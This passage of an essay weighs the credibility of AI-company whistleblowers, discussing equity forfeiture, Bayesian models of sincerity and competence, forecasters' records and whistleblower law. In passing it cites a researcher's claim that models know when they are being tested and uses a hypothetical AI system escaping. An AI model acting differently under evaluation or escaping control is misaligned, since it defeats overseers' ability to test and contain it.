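AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which they promise at hiring and hand over, or "vest", in instalments. New employees often have to stay for a minimum period to get any, and anyone who leaves loses their unvested shares. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) gives the industry's standard wait as 12 months. OpenAI cut its wait to six months in April 2025 and decided to abolish it that December. Anthropic still had a six-month wait when Coxon left, so a researcher who resigned after four months could lose all his shares there but not at OpenAI.

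Employees normally keep their vested shares when they leave a company, but until 2024 OpenAI's employees could lose theirs. Its paperwork for new employees said that anyone who left had to sign a release within 60 days or lose their vested equity. The release turned out to include a non-disparagement clause, which banned them from criticising the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the news site Vox, which reported that the ban lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Former employees who wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI therefore had to risk pay they had already earned.

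These terms make the silence of people who left OpenAI hard to interpret. Some may have had no worries, while others may have kept their worries quiet to keep their equity. Kokotajlo told Patel that friends of his had signed the paperwork on their last day without reading all of it, so they may not have known they were giving up the right to criticise the company.

After Vox's report in May 2024, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision allowing this and was embarrassed by it. According to Quartz, the company promised to drop the non-disparagement clause and release former employees from it, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

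### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign, putting his vested equity at risk. He told The New York Times that it was worth roughly $1.7 million and made up most of his net worth, according to the Times article carried by the NZ Herald. Patel later put the figure at $2 million or more, but the $1.7 million is the better figure because it is Kokotajlo's own. He had also estimated, in a LessWrong discussion started by the user simeon_c, that the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. If both of his estimates are right, losing it would have left the family with about $300,000.

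In May 2024 Kokotajlo confirmed that he still had his vested equity, so it is wrong to say that he gave up $2 million. But the strength of a signal depends on what a person expects to lose when he acts, and Kokotajlo seems to have thought he might well lose the equity. If he put the chance at 50%, he was accepting an expected loss of $850,000.

Kokotajlo told Patel that one powerful argument for signing was that OpenAI would never dare to enforce the agreement, so he could take the money and criticise the company anyway. Because the agreement was secret, someone who only wanted to look principled might have found that argument hard to resist. Kokotajlo said he was afraid throughout, especially of breaking the law by accident.

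His reasons fit Spence's condition closely. He expected AI to transform the world by the end of the decade and doubted that extra money would matter much afterwards. In 2024 he put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. These beliefs made it easier for him to refuse, which makes the refusal less heroic but better evidence that he held them. He also said his family already had plenty of money, but this is less informative because someone equally well-off who was only pretending to hold these beliefs could have afforded to refuse too.

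A person may also give up shares because he thinks they are overpriced. Fortune (2026) describes Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had much of his wealth in OpenAI equity that he could not yet sell and considered overvalued. Someone who shared his view could forfeit shares without fearing a catastrophe, because he would expect to lose fairly little money. Kokotajlo's forecasts, however, gave him reason to expect the shares to gain value. OpenAI's valuation rose from about $80 billion when he left to $500 billion in October 2025, so the equity he had been ready to lose probably became worth several times as much.

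Leopold Aschenbrenner may have suffered the loss that Kokotajlo escaped. Kokotajlo told Patel that, as he understood it, Aschenbrenner had been at OpenAI for less than a year when it dismissed him, so none of his equity had vested. The company offered to let some of it vest if he signed, and he refused. Kokotajlo believed Aschenbrenner never got the equity back but was not certain. A public outcry was less likely to help Aschenbrenner, because OpenAI had offered him something extra instead of threatening to take away what he had earned.

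### Coxon's two sets of shares

Coxon lost his Anthropic shares but has not said how much they were worth. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee. If Anthropic had promised Coxon the same amount for a year's work, six months' shares would have been worth $750,000, though the true figure could easily be half or double that. He had already worked four of the six months needed to collect those shares.

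Axios contrasts Coxon with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. NDTV also emphasises that he did not wait for the money, and adds that he did not want to make Anthropic more valuable if he no longer believed in what it was building. That is a moral reason for leaving, but in the words Axios quotes, Coxon says only that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation.

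Coxon's choice of date supports his sincerity less than it first seems to. His shares would have vested in early November, and Anthropic's share sale went ahead that month. Leaving in September let him speak while investors and legislators were still deciding what to think of the company. A sincere critic would have wanted that, but so would someone seeking fame. Leaving two months early shows that he cared about something more than the shares, but not what it was.

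He also kept his equity in OpenAI, and the political philosopher Rob Reich pressed him on this at Stanford University in November 2026. The question is a good one because Coxon had spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI, so the shares he kept may well be worth more than the ones he lost. If they are worth several million dollars, losing another $750,000 hurts him much less than losing 85% of the family's wealth would have hurt the Kokotajlos.

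Keeping the shares also exposes Coxon to a charge of hypocrisy, because he stands to profit from a company he accuses of gambling with people's lives. He can't sell them whenever he likes, since OpenAI lets staff sell their equity only at sales it organises. But he could promise to give away the proceeds, and a binding promise would be a new costly signal. Even if he is a hypocrite, he may still be sincere, because a person can think a company is dangerous and still want its money. Coxon also attacked OpenAI even though his shares gave him a reason to go easy on it.

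The same question applies to Kokotajlo, unless he has since sold his OpenAI equity or given it away. Few people have asked him, perhaps because they think he lost the equity.

### Leaving late in a career

Geoffrey Hinton seems to have given up much less when he left Google in May 2023. He was 75 and had worked there for a decade, and Google had bought his small company for $44 million in 2013. He said his age was one reason for leaving. Someone close to retirement could have resigned just as easily without believing the warnings, so the resignation alone is weak evidence that he meant them.

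Hinton probably sacrificed more by what he said than by resigning. He owes his fame to neural networks, yet he told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. Few scientists would say that to improve their reputation. He also said that Google had acted very responsibly, which makes revenge an unlikely motive. Although someone at the end of a career has little to lose by speaking out, he also gains little by exaggerating, so listeners need less proof of sacrifice from him than from an ambitious 27-year-old.

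### Rewards that offset the sacrifice

A resignation is persuasive only if the person loses more than they gain by it, just as the KGB's false volunteers were persuasive only if their information seemed to hurt the KGB. Listeners should therefore subtract any expected reward from what the person gave up. Plausible rewards are attention, grants, a new job and the approval of people whose opinion matters to them.

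Coxon received enormous attention, but he could hardly have counted on it, because earlier resignation posts had reached far smaller audiences. Anyone who resigned after him, including David Robinson in October, knew how large the audience could be. So later resignations are slightly weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's, even if everyone who resigned was honest.

The table shows how the signal changes as the rewards attract more pretenders. It assumes that 10% of sincere critics would still forfeit their shares.

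| Insincere critics who would forfeit | Belief in sincerity, starting at 50% | Belief in sincerity, starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 83% |
| 2% | 83% | 56% |
| 5% | 67% | 33% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% |

Grants and new jobs are easier to predict than fame. Kokotajlo now runs a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, and other critics can hope for similar work. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The next wave of such funding depends on AI companies going public, so a researcher who leaves an AI company for one of these groups may still depend indirectly on the price of AI shares.

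Even so, few nonprofits could match an AI company's pay. A researcher who attacks his employer in public may also find that none of its rivals will hire him. If that cost him $1.5 million a year for three years, he would lose $4.5 million, far more than the $750,000 that Coxon might have lost in shares. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a critic has given up future jobs in the industry. Many researchers leave AI companies to start their own, as Ho did, and some investors might like a founder with a reputation for candour.

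Approval can also help a career. In the discussion that simeon_c started, one commenter argued that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI developer should probably not hold a leading position in AI safety, and thought Kokotajlo had a decent chance of such a position. So refusing to sign made him more employable within that community. It would have done the same for an ambitious person who was only pretending to be sincere, though Kokotajlo does not sound like one in the discussion. He wrote that he wasn't sure the sacrifice had been worth it, didn't yet know what he wanted to say about OpenAI, and was a bit scared of media attention.

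simeon_c had suggested that funders repay part of what Kokotajlo lost, both to reward him and to encourage others. Repaying him would not have weakened the evidence of his own sincerity if he hadn't expected it when he refused. But later critics would expect it, and the sacrifice would become cheaper for pretenders too. Suppose that 40% of sincere critics and 10% of insincere ones would forfeit if they expected repayment. The public would hear from four times as many sincere critics as before, but each forfeiture would turn even odds into only 4 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. That may be a good trade, since the purpose of protecting critics is to learn what they know, and their sincerity is only part of that.

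### People who warn and stay

In his resignation posts, Coxon called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Most of his colleagues stayed, including some who agreed with him in public. Staying could be taken as a sign that those who agreed don't believe what they say, on the assumption that people who thought their employer might help to kill everyone would leave.

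The percentages used earlier give little support to that conclusion. If 10% of sincere critics and 0.5% of insincere ones would forfeit their shares, then 90% of the sincere and 99.5% of the insincere would keep them. Because few critics in either group would make the sacrifice, learning that one has stayed should lower a hearer's belief in her sincerity only from 50% to about 47%. If forfeiting is ten times rarer in both groups, a forfeiture still produces odds of 20 to 1 in favor of sincerity, but staying lowers belief by less than one percentage point.

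Sincere people can have good reasons to stay. Hubinger may reasonably think that his alignment work makes Anthropic's models safer or that a successor would worry less. An engineer who makes the models more powerful can't defend staying so easily, because her work adds to the danger she describes. The belief that staying helps is also convenient for anyone with a large salary. An employee could make it more credible by stating in advance what would cause her to resign. If that happened and she stayed, the public would have a much better reason to doubt her.

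Employees who warn and stay may also be taking a risk, depending on their employer. In June 2024, several OpenAI employees supported an open letter about AI risks and whistleblowing but withheld their names because they feared retaliation, Kokotajlo said in the NZ Herald article. An anonymous supporter risks less than a named one, so outsiders can infer little about her sincerity, though she can't be seeking fame. Hubinger used his name, but his chief executive published similar worries three days later, so he probably risked less than a named OpenAI employee would have in 2024.

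An employee who stays and keeps her shares can still be accused of hype, because she hasn't given up anything that would rule it out. But the public would lose a great deal by listening only to people who quit. An employee who stays can report on next month's models, whereas Coxon's direct knowledge of Anthropic ends in September 2026.

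## Whether a sincere warning is more likely to be accurate

According to The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Bernard Williams divided truthfulness into two virtues, Accuracy and Sincerity, in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). A person with Accuracy takes care to find out what is true, and a person with Sincerity says what she believes. A researcher who forfeits her shares to warn the public gives good evidence of her Sincerity, but people also make large sacrifices for beliefs they formed carelessly.

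Williams's Accuracy is a quality of people, so it does not guarantee that what they say is true. A careful engineer may still be wrong because her job doesn't give her access to the evidence, or because nobody has the evidence yet. Competence therefore has to include access to the facts and skill in interpreting them, as well as care.

### Multiplying sincerity by competence

In Bovens and Hartmann's formula, r is the probability that a source is reliable, and a reliable source has to be both sincere and competent. If sincerity and competence are independent, r is the probability that the source is sincere multiplied by the probability that she is competent.

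In the earlier example, an employee announces that an AI system has escaped, to a hearer whose belief started at 10% and who sets *a* at 0.5. If he thinks she is 50% likely to be sincere and 30% likely to be competent to know, r is 0.15, and her announcement raises his belief to 13%. If she gives up her shares and he becomes 95% sure that she is sincere, r rises to 0.285, but his belief only reaches 17%. If he also learns that she ran the test herself, and raises his estimate of her competence to 90%, his belief rises to 59%.

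| Probability that she is sincere | Competence 0.3 | Competence 0.6 | Competence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 17% | 23% |
| 0.95 | 17% | 29% | 59% |
| 1 | 17% | 31% | 68% |

The sacrifice makes so little difference when competence is low because most of the people it clears of lying are still mistaken. Among 100 such employees, it cuts the number of suspected liars from 50 to 5, but only about 14 of the 45 it clears know what they are talking about.

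Even this may overstate the sacrifice's value as evidence. A true believer might announce an escape on weaker evidence than a liar would, since a liar has to worry about getting caught. If the hearer takes the sacrifice as a sign of zeal and raises *a* from 0.5 to 0.9, his belief ends at 14%, almost exactly where it was before the sacrifice.

On the other hand, someone about to lose a lot of money has a good reason to check her beliefs first. If checking them raised her competence from 0.3 to 0.5, with *a* still at 0.5, his belief would reach 24%. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in AI researchers.

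Resignation also selects for people with extreme views. Suppose 1,000 researchers honestly estimate the chance of catastrophe. Their average is 10%, but 20 of them put it at 70% or more, and only those 20 think it worth giving up their shares. The public then hears 20 sincere people say the chance is at least 70%, though the average across all 1,000 is 10%. Those 20 may have the best judgment, but when honest estimates vary this much, the highest are usually high partly because of error. Warnings from people who stay, such as Hubinger, partly correct for this selection.

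### A doctor who gave up his job

Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State University's health centre, lost his job in December 1954 because he would not stop promoting the teachings of Dorothy Martin. Martin, a Chicago-area housewife, believed aliens had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. While the group waited, Laughead told a fellow believer, "I've given up just about everything." Neither the flood nor the saucers came.

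The fellow believer was Henry Riecken, one of three psychologists studying the group undercover. He wrote *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) with Leon Festinger and Stanley Schachter. The book reported that the believers became more convinced after the prophecy failed and started recruiting. It became a classic, and people still cite it to show that nothing can change a committed believer's mind.

Kelly (2025) argues in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* that this part of the story is false. Festinger's newly unsealed papers showed him that the group had recruited eagerly before the date and fell apart soon after it. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected the saucermen to pick her up. Riecken had let the group treat him as a spiritual authority, and he prompted Laughead's speech by pretending to lose his own faith. Kelly also cites studies of other groups, including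 a Baha'i sect that lost members and conviction after its predicted apocalypse did not happen.

So the case is poor evidence that people who sacrifice a lot refuse to correct themselves, though it is a clear example of a man who sacrificed a lot for a false belief. But his belief was far less plausible than anything Coxon has said, and one doctor's case can't show how often people who make such sacrifices are wrong.

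### Experts with one big idea

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and international affairs, according to the Long Now Foundation (2007). Most of the experts presumably believed their own forecasts, but he said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that they were "pretty seriously overconfident". Conservatives did no better than liberals, and pessimists did no better than optimists.

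How they thought did matter. Tetlock found that people who draw on many smaller ideas, whom he called foxes, forecast better than hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. CXO Advisory, an investment research service, notes that hedgehogs did notably badly on long-term forecasts in their own field, perhaps because knowing more had made them less flexible. This suggests that AI researchers who fit every event into one theory of where the technology will lead are likely to forecast less accurately, whether they expect extinction or abundance.

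Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, lists several excuses that experts gave when their forecasts failed, including that the prediction had nearly come true and that they had "made the right mistake", since it is better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock tried adjusting the scores to allow for these excuses, and the hedgehogs still scored worse. The "right mistake" excuse confuses caution with accuracy, because it can be sensible to take precautions against a 10% danger but it is still inaccurate to call the danger 70%.

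*Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011) describes a debate in which the economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs. He argued that nobody can do well at the kind of forecast Tetlock scored, but that hedgehogs excel at conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to the economy if the government spends more. Many AI warnings are also conditional, including what Coxon told WIRED. Cochrane's defence could therefore apply to him, but his forecast can be tested only if its condition is met, which everyone hopes won't happen.

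### What an insider can see

An insider's competence varies with the claim. Coxon's interview with Axios contains all three of the main kinds.

| Kind of claim | Coxon's example | What his job added |
|---|---|---|
| Something observed | Models know when people are testing them | A lot, since he worked with them |
| An inference about the company | Pressure to race will lead it to "skip steps in the oversight process" | Some, since he saw the pressure but only part of the company |
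| A forecast for the world | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Little beyond an early look at new models |

Coxon called the first of these claims "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A reader might give him 0.95 for sincerity on all three claims, but 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for competence. If each claim had seemed 10% likely at first, the reader should now consider them 59%, 29% and 17% likely, as the middle row of the earlier table shows. The competence figures are guesses, but it would certainly be wrong to treat the thread as one claim with one level of credibility.

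Inside access doesn't guarantee an accurate judgement, though. Hubinger and Coxon could both see Anthropic from the inside, but they disagreed about whether it was acting responsibly, so at least one of them was wrong.

Coxon's admission that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety is also evidence that it had not done so, but how strong depends on whether he would have noticed. Suppose a reader thinks it 50% likely that such a compromise had happened, and gives a pretraining researcher a 30% chance of spotting it in four months. Learning that he saw nothing should lower the reader's estimate only to 41%. The admission does more for Coxon's own credibility, because someone making up a case against Anthropic would be unlikely to leave out the most damaging claim.

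Evidence from company hotlines suggests that people who saw something themselves do not make better witnesses than people who heard about it. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports by employees of more than 1,000 listed American firms, using data from the hotline provider NAVEX. According to the paper, managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones. For example, if they upheld 30 of every 100 first-hand reports, they would uphold about 44 of every 100 second-hand ones.

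One possible reason is that people who report first-hand are often parties to the dispute. According to JD Supra, the largest category of reports concerned human resources. A complaint about a manager's behaviour may come down to one person's word against another's. Someone who passes on a colleague's story may have less at stake, and may wait until she has heard it from several people.

These figures have weaknesses. Managers decided which reports to uphold, and they might find it easier to reject a complaint from someone they already dislike. NAVEX also has a commercial interest in showing that reports are useful. And few of the reports can have resembled a warning about an AI system. Still, the figures are a reason to listen to an employee who repeats what several people on the safety team have told her, even if she saw none of it herself.

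### How insiders' forecasts have turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast of extinction. But some of the same people have made forecasts about AI that have come due.

Daniel Kokotajlo published his first forecast in 2021, in a blog post called *What 2026 Looks Like*. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander says a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Alexander is a friendly judge, since he worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, but the post is public and anyone can check it. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote it, so his most impressive forecast did not come from working at an AI company. This suggests that its accuracy came from his skill at forecasting rather than from inside access.

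*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then improves itself to superintelligence during 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the pace the scenario described. At that rate, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The grading was a self-assessment, though it reported some embarrassing misses.

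In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. He writes that by October 2026 the pace of progress looked better, at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. The scenario showed the course of events its writers thought was the single most likely, but their median dates were later.

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay about the coming decade, in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) found that by May 2026 eight of his concrete predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true and eight had failed. In *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Varun (2026) quotes a New Yorker article that credits him with several more successes.

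| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: best score of 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*: leading company earning $18 billion a year by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| *AI 2027*: leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| *AI 2027*: rivals three to nine months behind the leader | Zero to two months |
| Aschenbrenner: spending on AI infrastructure rivals the US defence budget by 2027 | Happened |
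| Aschenbrenner: electrical power, not chips, limits the American build-out | Happened |
| Aschenbrenner: Chinese spies target AI companies | Happened |
| Aschenbrenner: AI companies merge voluntarily | Had not happened |
| Aschenbrenner: the United States tightens its export controls | Did not happen |

The entry on spies is relevant to the memo that Aschenbrenner says contributed to his firing. He was right that foreign spies would target companies like OpenAI, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's security was as weak as he claimed.

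The failed predictions that Dubach lists all concern what companies and governments would do, such as Congress providing trillions of dollars and democracies forming a coalition. A few may have been judged too early, because Aschenbrenner didn't expect the state to absorb the leading companies into a national project until 2027 or 2028. But the pattern matters for warnings of extinction such as Hubinger's 10%, which depends on how capable AI becomes, and also on whether companies slow down, governments step in and researchers solve alignment in time. Someone who has forecast AI capabilities very well may be no better than others at forecasting the rest.

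Famous forecasters are also a misleading sample. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner have large audiences partly because their early predictions looked good, and insiders who predicted badly in 2021 have mostly been forgotten.

Todd avoids some of this problem by comparing whole groups over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred. A listener who took the leaders' "in six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

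Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. More than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey in December 2024, and their median forecast was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seemed to have solved one by October 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important problems. The survey appears to be the one that Alexander used to show that academics also fear catastrophe. Academics are useful witnesses because they are independent of the companies, but that independence did not lead them to forecast AI well.

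Superforecasters are close to what Tetlock meant by foxes, so these results complicate his advice. Foxes may rely too much on how slowly things usually change, and do badly when something changes unusually fast. The best teams may combine foxes and hedgehogs. Eli Lifland, a successful superforecaster, co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo has also moved his dates in both directions. The team's forecasts became later during 2025, and then AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that he had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Someone defending a creed would be less likely to publish a change to later dates.

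Todd has his own stake in the question because he co-founded 80,000 Hours, which urges people to work on AI risk. But he also reports his own errors. For example, he gave AI only a 7% chance of making the breakthrough in mathematics by the end of 2027.

These records should give a listener more confidence in insiders' predictions of how fast AI will improve, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it will kill anyone. Amodei fears a far more capable swarm within six to twelve months. If his forecast is late in the way company leaders' other forecasts were, the swarm would arrive in six months to three years. That adjustment is based entirely on predictions about what AI can do, and it would be rash to assume that predictions of harm go wrong in the same way.

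### True information from people with bad motives

A warning from a self-interested speaker can be better evidence than one from a sincere speaker. In the table of sincerity and competence, a speaker who is only 50% likely to be sincere but well placed to know raises belief to 23%, while one who is almost certainly sincere but poorly placed to know raises it to 17%. American tax investigators learned a great deal from Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker who had taken part in the tax evasion he reported.

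A forecast can be right even when the forecaster has a financial interest in it. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted AI's advance in mathematics. Schmidt invests in technology companies, so people could have dismissed him as a salesman. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Aschenbrenner now has one of the most obvious financial interests of anyone who talks about AI. He runs a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, which trades on his forecasts. Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* that in November 2026 he told investors to expect "full-on superintelligence in 2028" and backed Anthropic. Aschenbrenner's wife is Amodei's chief of staff, according to Varun.

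His financial interest gives him a reason to exaggerate, but he also loses money when he is wrong. His fund lost an estimated $30 billion in July (Lutz, 2026, *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*) and 65% of its value over the third quarter, though earlier gains meant it was still up 88.5% for the year. Those results are a better guide to his judgement than his letters, because he chose the investments before knowing how they would turn out, whereas the letters can also raise the price of shares he already owns. But even the profits mostly show that he understood demand for data centres and software, since an investor gets no return from being right about extinction.

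## Rules that set the whistleblower's motive aside

Legislators and judges have also had to decide how much a whistleblower's motive should matter. They mostly ask whether an employer may punish someone for making a report, which is narrower than asking whether the report is true. European Union law ignores motive, British law lets it reduce compensation, and the European Court of Human Rights still weighs it. The United States pays some informers, including some who took part in the crime they reported.

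### Three European answers

The European Union's (2019) directive on whistleblowers sets a minimum level of protection for all member states. It protects a whistleblower who had reasonable grounds, given what she knew at the time, to believe her report was true, even if she was mistaken. Her motives are irrelevant, so an accountant who reports a real fraud because she hates her boss is protected. Anyone who knowingly reports something false is not protected, even if he does it because he thinks the company deserves to close.

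The directive is meant to help authorities enforce EU law, and they can use a true report whatever the motive behind it. A motive test would also make protection hard to predict, because an employee can judge the strength of her evidence before she reports but can't know how a judge will later view her motives. And since companies often retaliate against whistleblowers, an employer could create a grudge and then cite it in court.

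Britain's 1998 whistleblowing law originally included a motive test, protecting most disclosures only if workers made them in good faith. In 2004 the Court of Appeal interpreted this strictly in the case of a Mrs Street, who had accused the manager of the Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre of fraud. The employment tribunal had accepted that she believed her allegations but found that she made them out of personal antagonism, so she lost. Later that year, the inquiry into Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 patients, recommended abolishing the good faith requirement. Its chairman, Janet Smith, reasoned that the public can benefit from a report even if the messenger's motives are mixed.

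Parliament dropped the requirement that whistleblowers act in good faith in 2013. According to the official commentary on the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* (2013), a tribunal can instead reduce the compensation by up to 25% if good faith is lacking. A worker who acted out of spite would now lose at most £10,000 of a £40,000 award, whereas under the old rule she would have received nothing.

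At the same time, Parliament began requiring workers to reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest, though they need not be right, as Penningtons' *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 introduces wide-ranging employment law reforms* points out. A 2002 ruling had raised the possibility that a complaint about any part of a worker's own contract could count as whistleblowing, according to the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013). The law firm Kingsley Napley (2013) describes lawyers adding whistleblowing claims to ordinary dismissal cases, however flimsy the disclosure. Clyde & Co's *Changes to Protection for Whistleblowers* (2013) suggests that dropping good faith may have been meant to offset the new requirement. The new test concerns what the report is about, so a worker who reports a fraud out of spite can still meet it if they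 reasonably believe that the public should know.

In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights kept motive as one of the six factors it weighs in whistleblower cases. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC and gave a journalist 16 confidential documents, mostly the tax returns of multinational companies. PwC dismissed him, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. The European court ruled by 12 votes to 5 that his conviction violated his freedom of expression. It accepted the Luxembourg court's finding that he had not acted "for profit or in order to harm his employer".

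The six factors come from the court's 2008 judgment on Iacob Guja, who ran the press department of Moldova's prosecutor general. He lost his job for giving the media evidence of political interference in criminal proceedings, according to Whistleblowing International Network's *Guja v Moldova (ECtHR, 2008)*. Guja won, and 5RB's *Guja v Moldova* notes that the judges saw no reason to think he wanted personal advantage. But they wrote that a disclosure made from a grudge or for money "would not justify a particularly strong level of protection".

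The court also judges good faith by conduct, such as whether the employee first tried to solve the problem internally or went straight to the media. In an earlier case, it held that a man who relied only on a rumour could not have acted in good faith. So part of this test is about evidence and comes close to the EU's "reasonable grounds" requirement. The rest is about motive, and a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) criticised the court for scrutinising the whistleblower instead of making sure that the authorities deal with the disclosure.

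### The case for keeping a motive test

The best argument for the Strasbourg approach comes from Halet's case. The tax arrangements he exposed were legal in Luxembourg. An employer has no good claim to secrecy about a crime, but when an employee breaks a confidence to expose something lawful, judges have to weigh the public benefit against the harm to the employer and its clients. Whether the employee was trying to serve the public seems relevant to how much disloyalty they should excuse. Many warnings about AI also concern lawful conduct, since building advanced AI is legal.

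A motive test might also discourage people from using investigations to hurt others. Even an unsuccessful accusation takes up the accused's time and harms their reputation, and a hostile employee may pass on only the damaging documents.

A reasonable-belief test already excludes people who lie. A motive test also excludes people who have good grounds for what they report, and investigators usually want to hear from them. If a whistleblower leaves out reassuring documents, an investigator can ask the company for them. British law compromises by keeping a small penalty for whistleblowers who act out of spite, but this gives employers a financial reason to keep arguing about motive.

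### Paying informers

American law offers some informers a share of the money their information helps recover. Under a 2006 law, the Internal Revenue Service must generally pay them 15% to 30% of what it collects in large tax cases. The markets regulator, the SEC, pays 10% to 30% of penalties in cases worth more than $1 million.

Bradley Birkenfeld, an American banker at UBS in Switzerland, had helped rich Americans hide money from the IRS and had fought UBS over an unpaid bonus. In 2007 he began telling the American authorities how the bank's business worked, but prosecutors said he held back what he knew about his biggest client. In 2008 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to defraud the United States, and the next year a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. UBS paid $780 million to settle the American case against it and eventually handed over the names of thousands of clients. In September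 2012, weeks after Birkenfeld left prison, the IRS awarded him $104 million.

The 2006 law does take some account of guilt. The IRS can reduce an award to someone who planned and initiated the tax evasion, and must refuse one to anyone convicted for that role. Birkenfeld had taken part in a scheme that others had set up, so he could still collect. This rule stops people from creating a fraud in order to report it, but it doesn't require an informer to be sorry.

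The IRS pays an informer only after it has investigated and collected the money, so an informer who wants to be paid has a reason to bring evidence that will hold up when checked. German intelligence, by contrast, gave Curveball a flat and an income while it was still listening to his story.

In a study of corporate fraud, Alexander Dyck and his colleagues found some evidence that rewards encourage employees to expose it. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they can often sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, but only 14% in industries where they generally couldn't. They found no sign that the stronger incentive produced more frivolous suits. However, the number of cases was small, and health care differs from other industries in many ways.

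British financial regulators studied the American reward programmes and in 2014 advised against copying them. They saw no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports, and they worried about malicious ones. The SEC does receive many useless reports. Of the roughly 25,000 tips it counted in the 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 came from two people. Useless tips waste staff time but seldom lead to a wrongful penalty.

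Paolo Buccirossi, Giovanni Immordino and Giancarlo Spagnolo modelled the problem in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (2021). They concluded that large rewards are safe only where courts are accurate and the penalties for lying are severe. A simplified calculation shows why. Let R be the reward, S the penalty for a false report, and q the chance that a false report succeeds. If every failed lie leads to the penalty, lying doesn't pay as long as:

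(1 − q)S > qR

If a false claim has a 1% chance of winning a $10 million reward, a penalty of just over $100,000 is enough to deter a liar who cares only about money. If the chance is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $1.1 million. Rewards would therefore be much riskier for claims that investigators can't check well.

Whistleblower rewards would also be hard to apply to AI, because there is no recovered money to share when someone warns of a future catastrophe. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a 30% share of the largest fine would be $300,000, a fifth of the average stock pay at OpenAI.

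### What AI employees asked for and what they have

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Daniel Kokotajlo, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the signers because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The letter asked AI companies to make four commitments:

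- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity;
- to create an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff discuss their concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, asked those companies for four commitments, none of which depended on the speaker's motive. The signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, employees should try it before publishing confidential information. Legislators have since focused on protecting reports to officials and managers.

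| Rule | Who can use it | What they can report | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
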